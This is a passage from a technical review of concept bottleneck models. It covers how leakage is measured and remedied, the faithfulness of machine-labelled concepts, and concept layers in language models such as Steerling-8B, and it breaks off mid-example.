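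The remaining cause is a label predictor too simple for the task, which is awkward for anyone who chose a linear one to keep the model readable. An invented case shows how it works. Suppose the right answer is "yes" if a knee has exactly one of two signs, and that all four combinations are equally common. No linear rule can get this right from the true labels, and the best is right in three cases out of four. Now suppose that joint training has produced these scores, and that the model answers "yes" when they add up to more than 1.3:

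| Signs present | Spur score | Narrowing score | Sum | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Spur only | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Narrowing only | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |

Every score rounds to the correct label and every answer is right. But the spur score now also depends on the narrowing, and the concept predictor does the part of the reasoning that the label predictor can't. If a radiologist replaces the scores with the true values, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the model is right only when neither sign is present. The CTL and ICL are both 1.

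The experiments show the same effect. On a version of Shapes3D whose labels no linear rule could fully predict, a soft model with a linear label predictor was 99.8 per cent accurate and a hard one 85.4 per cent. The soft model gained the extra 14 points because its concept scores encoded part of the computation meant for the label predictor.

This may explain why Koh and colleagues' knee model responded less well to corrections when they made its label predictor linear, a result that puzzled them. If the relation between the signs and the grade isn't linear, the concept scores may have encoded some of the nonlinearity, which corrections would then remove. Nobody seems to have checked this on the knee data.

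On the synthetic tasks, hard and soft models were about equally accurate when the concepts were complete and the label predictor was flexible enough, so rounding the scores loses little accuracy under those conditions. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concept labels before building anything else. If even the most complex predictor does badly, the concepts are incomplete. A builder who can't add more concepts should conclude that the task doesn't suit this kind of model.

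In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread.

### Measuring all the scores together

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information that the scores add about the answer for someone who already knows every true concept. The method trains two classifiers to predict the answer, $q_b$ from the true labels alone and $q_a$ from the true labels and the scores together. The estimate is the average advantage of the better-informed classifier over $N$ test examples:

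$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log q_a\big(y^{(n)} \mid \hat{c}^{(n)}, c^{(n)}\big) - \log q_b\big(y^{(n)} \mid c^{(n)}\big)\Big]$$

Suppose two species are equally common, and the first classifier always gives the correct species a probability of 0.8 while the second always gives it 0.5. With base-2 logarithms, the estimate is −0.32 − (−1) = 0.68 bits.

Errors in the two classifiers carry over to the estimate, which is too low if the classifier with the scores learns badly and too high if the one without them does. In tests on synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimate usually fell as the leakage fell, but how reliably it did so depended on the type of classifier. Gradient-boosted decision trees worked best. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative. Most of these tests used artificial scores rather than the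 outputs of a trained model. In a preliminary test with jointly trained models, the estimate fell as the weight on the concept loss rose.

This measure and the CTL can disagree completely. In the example with two signs, the true labels already determine the answer, so the scores can't add anything and $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$ is zero, although the CTL is 1. The true labels also determine the answer in the standard bird data, where each species has its own combination of 112 labels, so by this measure no model can leak there, whatever its scores contain.

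The CTL has the opposite weakness, because it measures each score separately. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that scores "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. If both scores vary widely between photographs, neither reveals much by itself, but comparing them identifies the animal. A measure that uses all the scores together can detect this.

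The CTL can also miss extra information when it replaces information the score should contain. Suppose the answer has four equally likely values, determined by two coin tosses, and the concept is the first toss. A score that contains 0.53 bits about the first toss and 0.47 bits about the second provides one bit about the answer, the same as the true concept label. Its CTL is therefore zero, even though 0.47 bits of its information are about the second toss, which is not part of the concept.

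### Information that moves into the vectors

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector, so they need a different measure. Parisini and colleagues estimated how much each vector reveals about the answer and about the other concepts. Unlike the CTL, these estimates include information that the true labels would also reveal. But the concepts in the main datasets had little or no correlation with each other, so each vector should reveal little about the other concepts.

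If the vectors represented only their own yes-or-no concepts, they should have formed two clusters, for "present" and "absent". In every model Parisini and colleagues trained, the vectors also separated according to the answer. Models whose vectors contained more information about the answer had higher task accuracy, while concept accuracy made no clear difference. They conclude that these models depend heavily on leakage for their success. They also cite an earlier result from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, in which the models stayed about as accurate on birds with up to 90 per cent of the concepts removed.

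More training on concepts didn't solve this. As Parisini and colleagues raised the weight on the concept loss and the rate of simulated corrections, each vector represented its own concept better but also contained more information about the other concepts, while leakage in the concept probabilities fell. The user sees only the probabilities, so the explanation looks cleaner even though the extra information remains in the vectors that the label predictor uses.

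Training with simulated corrections can also make corrections look better than they should. A correction selects whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the concept's true value. The model can learn to put more information about the answer into that vector than into the other, so a correction improves the answer partly by supplying this information. Parisini and colleagues, who call this alignment leakage, found it on one of three synthetic datasets, so it may not be common.

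### Robots with a known rule

Any measure of leakage is hard to check on photographs because nobody knows exactly which properties determine the answer. To avoid this problem, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of computer-drawn robots in *Measuring What Matters*. The researchers choose the rule that makes each robot a "Glorp" or a "Drent" based on its body parts.

One experiment simulates a concept set compiled from too few examples. The classification rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. The training images contain only six of the ten foot designs, and the concept set lists those six designs instead of "pointy feet". In the test images, 40 per cent of the robots have one of the other four designs, so none of the listed foot concepts applies to them. Even with every concept corrected, a plain bottleneck model classified only 77 per cent of these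 robots correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the rest.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage in four kinds of model with this concept set. As a check, they also rounded each model's concept predictions to 0 or 1 and fed them back to the model. Rounding doesn't switch any concept between present and absent, so any effect on the answer must come from something else in the model. The last column shows the effect of supplying the true labels.

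| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy change, own rounded predictions | Accuracy change, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points | +27.7 points |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points | +9.3 points |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points | −6.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points | +3.5 points |

The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. The accuracy figures are averages over the robots whose answer was most likely to change if someone checked their concepts.

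The energy-based model has almost no leakage by either score because, before any correction, it predicts the robot's type directly from the image and doesn't use its concept scores. Someone who chose the model with the least leakage would therefore get the one whose concepts explain its uncorrected answers least.

The plain model shows the reverse. Its scores contain some extra information, perhaps because an unfamiliar pointy foot slightly raises the score for a familiar one. But giving it rounded predictions made no difference, so the extra information wasn't affecting its answers. A leakage score only measures what information the concept scores contain, so a separate test is needed to find out whether the model uses it.

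The concept embedding model is another example. For robots with unfamiliar feet, a probe trained on other such robots was about 99 per cent accurate at detecting from the model's vectors whether the feet were pointy. A probe trained on familiar feet was between 30 and 90 per cent accurate on the same robots, depending on the training run. The label predictor was also trained only on familiar feet, and it used foot shape much less when the design was new. The vectors contained the missing concept, but mostly in a form that the label predictor couldn't use.

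The rounding check also has a weakness, because it discards uncertainty about whether a concept is present. A score of 0.55 means the concept could easily be absent, but the label predictor loses this information when the score is rounded to 1. Skirzyński and colleagues applied the check to robots with uncertain concepts, so some of the 18-point drop may reflect lost uncertainty rather than leakage.

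The probabilistic model got worse even when corrections used the true labels. A correction replaces the vector the model computed from the image with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent". If the model never learned to detect a concept, these two fixed vectors are nearly identical, so a correction removes information from the image and adds almost none.

### Predicting hard concepts in sequence

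The most direct remedy is to pass only zeros and ones to the label predictor, but this usually lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues wanted to keep the protection against extra information without that loss, which they attribute partly to incomplete concept sets and partly to predicting each concept separately.

Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, and each is equally likely. A model that predicts the two separately gives each a probability of 0.5. If it then uses these probabilities to draw a zero or one for each, half the draws describe an impossible animal with both or neither. A soft model can learn that two scores of 0.5 mean "one or the other", but a label predictor that receives only zeros and ones can't.

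Their model therefore predicts the concepts in order, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

The method draws 200 complete sets of concepts in this way, runs the label predictor on each set, and averages the predictions. The concept probabilities still affect the average because they determine how often each set is drawn. But the label predictor learns from true concept labels, so it can't learn to use extra information encoded in those probabilities.

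Correcting one concept can change the probabilities of earlier concepts as well as later ones. Suppose the model gives fur a probability of 0.5, then scales a probability of 0.02 if there is fur and 0.9 if there isn't. When a user confirms scales, the model weights each draw by the probability of scales under that draw. The probability of fur falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.9), or about 2 per cent.

Havasi and colleagues tested the method on birds and on hospital records, where the task was to compute a warning score from concepts such as "severe fever". The concept columns show how often a model got every concept right at once, which is much harder than getting a high average accuracy.

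| Model | Birds, all concepts right | Birds, species right | Patients, all concepts right | Patients, score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft joint, weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Soft joint, weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft joint, weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard, separate concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

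On tasks with a complete concept set, the sequential method lost little accuracy. It came within one point of the best soft model on the bird task and slightly beat all the soft models on the patient task. It also responded best to corrections, while the jointly trained soft models got worse as users corrected more concepts.

By the training times Havasi and colleagues report, the sequential model took about five times as long to train as a soft one on the bird data and seven times as long on the patient data. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes a later design that models all the concepts together to avoid this slow sequence.

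The model got all 112 concepts right for 81.4 per cent of the birds and the species right for 81.7 per cent. It may detect the attributes very well, but a model that identified the species first and then assigned that species' usual concept labels would produce the same match. Predicting concepts in sequence makes this shortcut easier, because once the first few concepts have narrowed down the species, the model can infer "black wings" without using the wings in the image. The remedy may keep information about the answer out of the scores but still weaken the link between each score and its own part of the image.

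### A side channel with an off switch

When the concept set is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, $z$. Unlike most side channels, this one can be switched off. A small network learns which values of $z$ usually go with each combination of named concepts. When the side channel is off, the model draws $z$ from this network instead of from the image, so the answer depends on the image only through the named concepts.

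A user can therefore compare the model's predictions with the side channel on and off. If the model predicts "crow" both times, the named concepts were enough. If the prediction changes, the named concepts don't explain the original one. This comparison is more informative than a leaky score, which mixes the two sources of information.

The same model gives an estimate of how complete the concept set is:

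$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

If the concepts provide 2 bits of information about the answer, and the concepts and the image together provide 2.5, then $C$ is 0.8. But the estimate depends on how well the side channel has learned. A side channel that learned nothing would make any useful set of concepts look complete.

Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concepts. With the side channel on, the models were about as accurate as a leaky soft model, but with it off they performed like a hard model trained without one. This suggests that the side channel carried the information that soft scores would otherwise have leaked. Corrections still worked, though on birds they helped less when the model had only one or two groups of concepts. As the knee example with the side-channel value $r$ showed, working corrections don't prove that the named concepts decided the uncorrected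 answers. Parisini and colleagues also warn that a model can rely so heavily on a side channel that it becomes a black box.

### What a remedy would have to show

A remedy that keeps full accuracy with an incomplete concept set can't have removed all the extra information. In the task with three random numbers, two of the three concepts support at most 75 per cent accuracy. Any model that does better while naming only those two must be using other information, and a convincing remedy has to identify the source and report how much it contributed to each answer. A strict bottleneck with an incomplete concept set should be less accurate, as Almudévar and colleagues found when they penalised extra information on synthetic images.

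The remedy also has to make each score detect its concept accurately and represent nothing else, two requirements that Moreau separates. A low leakage score is weak evidence that it does both, because a model could also get one if it doesn't use its concepts, as with the energy-based model, or if the extra information is in a form that the measure can't detect.

The robots allow a more direct test. Elbows help determine whether a robot is a Glorp, but they aren't among the listed concepts. A researcher could draw pairs of robots identical except for their elbows, in images large enough for the elbows to be visible. The true concept labels in each pair are the same, so a strict bottleneck without leakage should give both robots the same answer. If the answers differ, replacing one concept score at a time with its value from the other image would show which scores carried the information.

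A second set of pairs could differ only in a listed concept, such as antennae. The antenna score should then change while the scores for the head, feet and mouth stay the same. If a remedy passed both tests over several training runs and with an incomplete concept set, it would have removed the extra information without losing the concept. For x-rays, one pair would show the same knee with and without the metal marker, and the other would show a knee with and without the spur.

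## Are explanations still faithful when another model supplies the concepts?

Most tests for leakage compare concept scores with true concept labels, which don't exist for most tasks. Wah and colleagues collected about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers to label their bird photographs. Radiologists would have to label x-rays, and they would have to go through every image again whenever someone added a concept. Many builders therefore let another model supply the concepts. This makes concept bottleneck models possible for almost any set of images, but it may mean that nobody checks whether a score called "bone spur" is related to bone spurs.

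### Two ways to avoid labelling

A post-hoc bottleneck adds concepts to a network that somebody has already trained. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced the method in 2023, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* describes how it works:

1. Freeze the network and take its output just before the last layer, so that each image $x$ becomes a list of numbers $z(x)$, its features.
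2. For each concept, find a direction $v_j$ (a concept activation vector, as in the zebra example) from pictures in another dataset, such as Broden, which has labels for textures, materials and parts of objects.
3. Score a new image by how far its features extend in that direction, $\hat{c}_j = v_j \cdot z(x)$.
4. Train a label predictor, usually a linear one, on the scores.

For example, if an image has the features (2, 1) and the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

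With CLIP, the builder doesn't need example pictures. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. The list for the word "striped" can therefore serve as the direction for that concept.

Label-free bottlenecks, which Oikarinen, Das and colleagues introduced in the same year, also get the list of concepts from a model. A language model lists features that would help someone recognise each class. CLIP then measures how similar each training image is to each phrase $t$ on the list:

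$$\text{sim}(x,t) = \frac{e_V(x) \cdot e_T(t)}{\|e_V(x)\|\,\|e_T(t)\|}$$

Here $e_V$ and $e_T$ are the image and text networks, and the result lies between −1 and 1. The builder trains a concept layer to reproduce these similarities, giving more weight to strong matches, then trains a label predictor with mostly zero weights.

An image can be similar to a phrase without showing what the phrase describes. A close-up of a crow's head might be quite similar to "black wings", because captions of crows often mention black wings. Some of the phrases don't describe anything visible. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* found "Loud, rasping voice" and "A Mohs hardness of 10" among the published concepts for recognising birds. A photograph has no sound, so the score for "Loud, rasping voice" must depend on something else.

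### Random concepts

Researchers test whether the concepts matter by replacing their directions with random ones. Random concepts can still support high accuracy, as they did on handwritten digits. For example, suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and someone invents two concepts, "melancholy" with the score $z_1 + z_2$ and "Tuesday" with the score $z_1 - z_2$. Half the sum of the scores is $z_1$ and half their difference is $z_2$, so a linear label predictor can recover both numbers and copy whatever the original network did.

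Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version. Suppose the network has $d$ features and its own last layer computes a weighted sum of them with weights $w$. A weighted sum of $k$ random concept scores can approximate that output with an expected squared error of at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \quad \text{for } k < d$$

and with no error once $k$ reaches $d$. The constant $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how much the features vary in their most variable direction. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reduce it to zero.

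Fewer than $d$ concepts may be enough in practice, because a network's features usually vary in far fewer than $d$ independent ways. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* compared random concepts with concepts from a language model, a database of general knowledge and Broden on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object and animal. The meaningful concepts gave only slightly higher task accuracy than the same number of random ones. High task accuracy therefore does not show that the concepts are meaningful.

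### Five concepts for each class

Srivastava and colleagues propose to limit how many concepts can count towards each class. For $C$ classes, $k$ concepts and label-predictor weights $W_{ij}$, they define the number of effective concepts as the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}$$

They also label concepts differently. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a description, draws a box around each concept it detects in the training images, and a concept counts as present if at least one of its boxes has high enough confidence. Some training images are crops of a single box, which should encourage the concept layer to use that part of the picture.

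The table shows task accuracy with an average of five concepts per class. "VLG-CBM" is their own model.

| Images | Network | Random concepts | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
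| Birds | Trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With CLIP's features, the limit works as intended, and random concepts fall well behind. In the last row, however, random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. The network in that row had already learned to tell the species apart, so almost any combination of its features carries some information about the species. How much the limit lowers the accuracy of meaningless concepts therefore depends on the network that supplies the features.

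The limit makes a short explanation more complete. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each species in several bird models and counted how many predictions changed. In the label-free model 49 per cent changed, compared with 81 per cent in LaBo, a similar model that feeds CLIP's similarities directly to the label predictor. Only 0.12 per cent changed in VLG-CBM, as we'd expect, because it already had about five weights per species.

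Even so, five concepts don't fully explain a decision. The model predicts the species with the highest total out of 200, and each total has about five weights of its own, so a prediction depends on about 1,000 weights. The concepts listed for "crow" explain why the crow's total was high, but not why the raven's was lower.

A less obvious problem is that VLG-CBM's concept labels depend on the image's true class, because Srivastava and colleagues prompt the detector only with the concepts listed for that class. Suppose the list for magpies includes "long tail" and the list for pheasants doesn't. Every pheasant is then labeled "absent" for "long tail", even though pheasants have long tails, and the concept layer learns to score magpies high and pheasants low. If the detector found every listed concept in every image, the labels would identify the class perfectly but contain no information about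 the individual image beyond that. The majority vote in the bird data causes a similar problem, but here the labels can also be wrong about the species.

### Comparison with human labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares existing human labels with labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images. All three models label the same concepts. Precision is the share of the concepts a model marks as present that are actually in the image, and recall is the share of the concepts in the image that the model marks as present.

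On birds, Grounding DINO reached 97 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall. On photographs of celebrities' faces, no annotator exceeded 69 per cent on either measure. Results were worst on the computer-drawn images of Shapes3D, even though the concepts are as simple as "red wall". CLIP did best overall there, with about 30 per cent on both measures. The researchers suspect that these images are too unlike the pictures the annotators learned from.

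The bird result may overstate the detector's accuracy. If the researchers kept the step of prompting it only with concepts for the true species, that list alone could explain much of its agreement with the human reference labels, because those labels also describe the species.

The researchers then trained bottleneck models on the machine-supplied concepts. Their figures for concept quality are hard to interpret. They report an AUC of 0.41 for the label-free model on faces, which would be worse than guessing, but *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports 0.68. The two papers probably calculated the AUC differently. The table uses the follow-up's figures, which give task performance as an F1 score.

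| Images | Task F1, human labels | Task F1, label-free | Concept AUC, human labels | Concept AUC, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Skin lesions | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Birds | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

On birds, the label-free model identified species almost as well as the model trained on human labels, although its concept scores were no better than guesses. On faces, where the task is to predict gender, it did better than the human-label model at the task but much worse on the concepts. VLG-CBM had good concepts on birds, with an AUC of 0.91, but on faces it scored 0.98 on the task with a concept AUC of only 0.62. Good task performance can therefore hide bad concepts, although on skin lesions both task performance and concepts were poor.

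If the face scores match their names so badly, the information about gender must reach the label predictor in some other form. To measure this, the earlier paper ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. It trains one classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on their scores, then repeats this with more concepts. The average advantage of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for the model trained on human labels, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 for a model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers. On birds it was 0.10 or less for every model, even those with the worst concepts, partly because the true labels already determine the species and the scores can't improve much on them.

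The annotators in these experiments are small by current standards, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* leaves larger ones to future work because of their cost. Stronger models may label images much more accurately, but that alone wouldn't remove leakage, since the models trained on human labels leaked too.

### A label predictor that hides the problem

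A label predictor trained on bad concept scores can learn to compensate for them. To expose this, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the trained label predictor with a rule that is correct for the true concepts.

The test images each show one object with a colour, a shape and a texture, such as a red striped square, and the task is to say which of 36 objects it is. The researchers trained concept layers on eight sources of labels:

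| Source of concept labels | Concepts right | Objects right, trained predictor | Objects right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Other kinds of pictures, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
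| Task images, CLIP's labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3, another image network | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO's labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All eight models looked excellent when judged only by their trained predictors. With the correct rule instead, accuracy fell to 21 per cent for the model that learned its concepts from other kinds of pictures, even though its concept layer had been 98 per cent accurate on those other pictures. With Grounding DINO's labels, accuracy was 4 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for guessing. The detector often failed to find the concepts, and a layer that usually predicts "absent" can be right about most concepts but useless for identifying the object. Plain shapes on white backgrounds are unusually hard for a detector trained on photographs, so the 4 per cent shouldn't be taken as typical.

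The paper traces these failures to two causes and proposes a measure for each. One cause is a difference between the images that define a concept and the images in the task. To measure it, the builder trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and calculates $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ from its error rate $\varepsilon$. The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. Its correlation with the change in concept error between the two sets was above 0.9 on the drawn shapes and above 0.85 in a comparison of bird photographs with Broden. The measure can be calculated without concept labels for the task images, but a harmless difference in background could also raise it.

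The other cause is systematic labelling errors. If $\tilde{c}$ is the machine's label for a concept and $c$ the true one, training on the machine's labels gives the same concept layer as training on the true ones when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c)\, z_j\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every feature } j$$

Suppose an annotator reports a boat in every picture of water, and a fifth of all images show water without a boat. If a feature is 1 for water and 0 otherwise, the label error times that feature averages 0.2 over all images, and the concept layer learns to raise the "boat" score whenever there is water. Errors unrelated to the picture's content should do less damage, which is consistent with the good result for randomly flipped labels.

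Strictly, random flips don't satisfy this condition. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the labels for pictures with a boat average 0.75 instead of 1, and those for pictures without one average 0.25 instead of 0. The layer learns scores that are too close to 0.5 but still on the correct side of it. These scores classify concepts correctly but don't meet the paper's definition of faithfulness, which requires each score to equal the best estimate of the true concept.

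The paper measures systematic errors by the correlation between an annotator's mistakes and the network's features. This averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and Grounding DINO is the paper's preferred annotator because its average is lowest. Yet Grounding DINO's labels led to by far the worst result with the correct rule. The correlation alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing an annotator, and computing it requires the true concept labels that the builder was trying to do without. The paper doesn't fix either cause, but it suggests that future work adapt concept layers to the task images and correct systematic errors in the labels.

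### Concepts found first and named afterwards

A builder can start with what a network already represents, instead of choosing concepts and then looking for them in the network. In the "discover-then-name" method of Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), a sparse autoencoder rewrites each image's features as a combination of a few items from a long list that it learns from the data. Each item becomes a concept, and CLIP supplies its name.

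This avoids imposing a word on a network that may have no matching feature. But the name is a guess made after the feature has been learned, so Rudin's concern about explanations added afterwards applies again. If a feature responds to boats on water, "boat", "water" and "harbour" all fit. The label predictor uses the feature the same way whatever its name, so good task accuracy can't show which name is right.

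There is little evidence on whether such names are accurate. Debole and colleagues leave these models out of their comparison because the discovered concepts have no true labels, which makes their accuracy hard to measure. People could still label a sample of images for each name, but that would require some of the work the method was meant to avoid.

### How to check the names

The human labelling required may be manageable. Debole and colleagues propose a model that uses CLIP or DINOv3 features for every image but needs expert labels for only 340. It predicts a concept in a new image from the labelled images with the most similar features, and becomes less certain when no labelled image is similar. On skin lesions, its concept AUC was 0.88 with CLIP and 0.92 with DINOv3. The label-free model scored 0.56, and a standard bottleneck model with labels for all 7,000 training images scored 0.91.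 On faces, the proposed model scored 0.82 with CLIP and 0.83 with DINOv3, clearly below the 0.93 achieved with full labelling.

The AUC on birds was at least 0.92, but this is weaker evidence because the labelled photograph closest to one of a crow probably shows another crow.

A convincing check would therefore use images that break the usual associations. For a score called "boat", people would label pictures of boats on water, boats on land, water without boats, and scenes with neither. A score that means "boat" should be high for the first two groups and low for the others. For "bone spur", radiologists could select knees with spurs but little narrowing, and knees with narrowing but no spurs.

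The builder could then repeat the correct-rule test, but replace the rule with a label predictor fitted to the human labels. Comparing the named concepts with the same number of random concepts, under the same limit on how many each class may use, would show whether the named concepts contribute anything to the task that random ones don't.

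## Do concept layers explain what language models do?

Unlike a bird classifier, which chooses among 200 species, a language model has to choose every word it writes. At each step, it scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Knowing that a passage is a formal complaint to a landlord narrows the choice, but doesn't determine whether the next word is "the" or "my". Any concept set for writing text is therefore incomplete, and both text-writing designs described here add a side channel. The value of their explanations depends on how much information passes through that channel and whether the named concepts match their names.

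### Sorting reviews by concept

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built models for classifying text and for the harder task of generating it. For the classifiers, they asked ChatGPT to list features of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. They then scored each concept against each text with a sentence embedding model, because asking a language model about every pair would have taken over 266 million queries for one dataset. The embedding model is a network $\mathcal{E}$ that turns a phrase or passage into a list of numbers. The score of concept $c_j$ for text $x$ is $\mathcal{E}(c_j) \cdot \mathcal{E}(x)$, which is high when the two have similar meanings.

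They corrected these scores using each text's correct class before training the concept layer on them. They set a score to zero if it was negative or if ChatGPT had listed the concept for a class other than the text's own. The table shows the effect on task accuracy.

| Texts | Without correction | With correction | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
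| News stories | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

After the correction, only concepts from the true class can score above zero, so the labels reveal the class. In training, a negative review that praises the lobster and complains about the price gets a zero for "amazing flavors". VLG-CBM's labels for birds had the same weakness. Sun and colleagues credit the gain to more accurate concept labels, but here too some of it may come from concept scores that reveal the class.

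However, the scores didn't just become copies of the class. In one such review, the trained model still gave "amazing flavors" a positive score. When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced", 2,726 Yelp predictions changed from negative to positive, so the model did use that score. A separate language model classified 79 per cent of those reviews as complaining about prices. That is encouraging, but it would mean more if compared with the share of all negative reviews that complain about prices.

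They also tested what they call faithfulness by asking online workers to rate how well each concept's name fitted the texts that scored highest on it. The new model averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a model whose labels came from a language model. Workers also tended to prefer the new model's explanations, but such preferences measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Making a writing model use its concepts

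For text generation, Sun and colleagues placed unlabelled units beside the concept units near the end of Llama3-8B, an open language model. In this hybrid design, a final linear layer computes every token's score from both kinds of unit. The concepts were just each dataset's categories, such as world, sport, business and technology for news.

To stop the final layer from ignoring the concepts, as it can in hybrid models, they trained a linear classifier to guess the concept from the unlabelled units, and trained those units to make it fail. If the classifier gives concept $k$ a probability $p_k$, the units learn to reduce

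$$\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With four concepts, this is 0 when the classifier is certain and reaches its minimum of about −1.39 when the classifier gives each concept a probability of 0.25.

They then tested steering, which means changing a model's internal values to influence what it writes. They set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write without a prompt, and had another classifier check whether the text fitted the chosen concept.

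| Texts | Concepts | Concept accuracy, without / with adversarial training | Steering success, without / with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96.8% / 96.4% | 57% / 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.3% / 98.6% | 69% / 95% |
| News stories | 4 | 94.2% / 94.4% | 52% / 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 99.3% / 99.2% | 21% / 76% |

Concept accuracy hardly changed, but steering success rose by at least 25 points on every dataset. Laguna and colleagues saw the same pattern with chest X-rays.

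Successful steering does not explain a model's ordinary output. Setting a unit to 100, a deliberately large value, shows what the unit can do under intervention, but not what it contributes otherwise. The adversarial training removes only information that a linear classifier can find. Four news categories can explain why a text is about sport, but not why it says that the home team lost.

### One token's score in Steerling-8B

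Guide Labs has tried to cover far more of the text, with about 33,000 labelled concepts. The company introduced its 8-billion-parameter model in a February 2026 post, *Steerling-8B*, and gave the details in a June technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Steerling-8B fills in blocks of blank tokens over several steps instead of writing strictly from left to right.

The concept labels come from machines. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and Guide Labs grouped the tags into concepts and trained an annotator to label the whole training text of over a trillion tokens. An automated judge rated 97.5 per cent of a large sample of tags as at least minimally present in their passages. People checked a sample of 50 passages and gave slightly higher ratings than the judge did.

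An ordinary language model summarises the context of each token in a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and computes every token's score from it. Steerling-8B first divides $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Here $k_i$ is the score of labelled concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is a list of numbers that the model has learned for that concept. The second part does the same for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts, which the model works out for itself. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other two leave over. If $W_y$ holds the output weights for token $y$, that token's score is

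$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden state is (3, 1) and the weights for the token "stock" are (2, 1). The token's score is then 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. It divides as follows:

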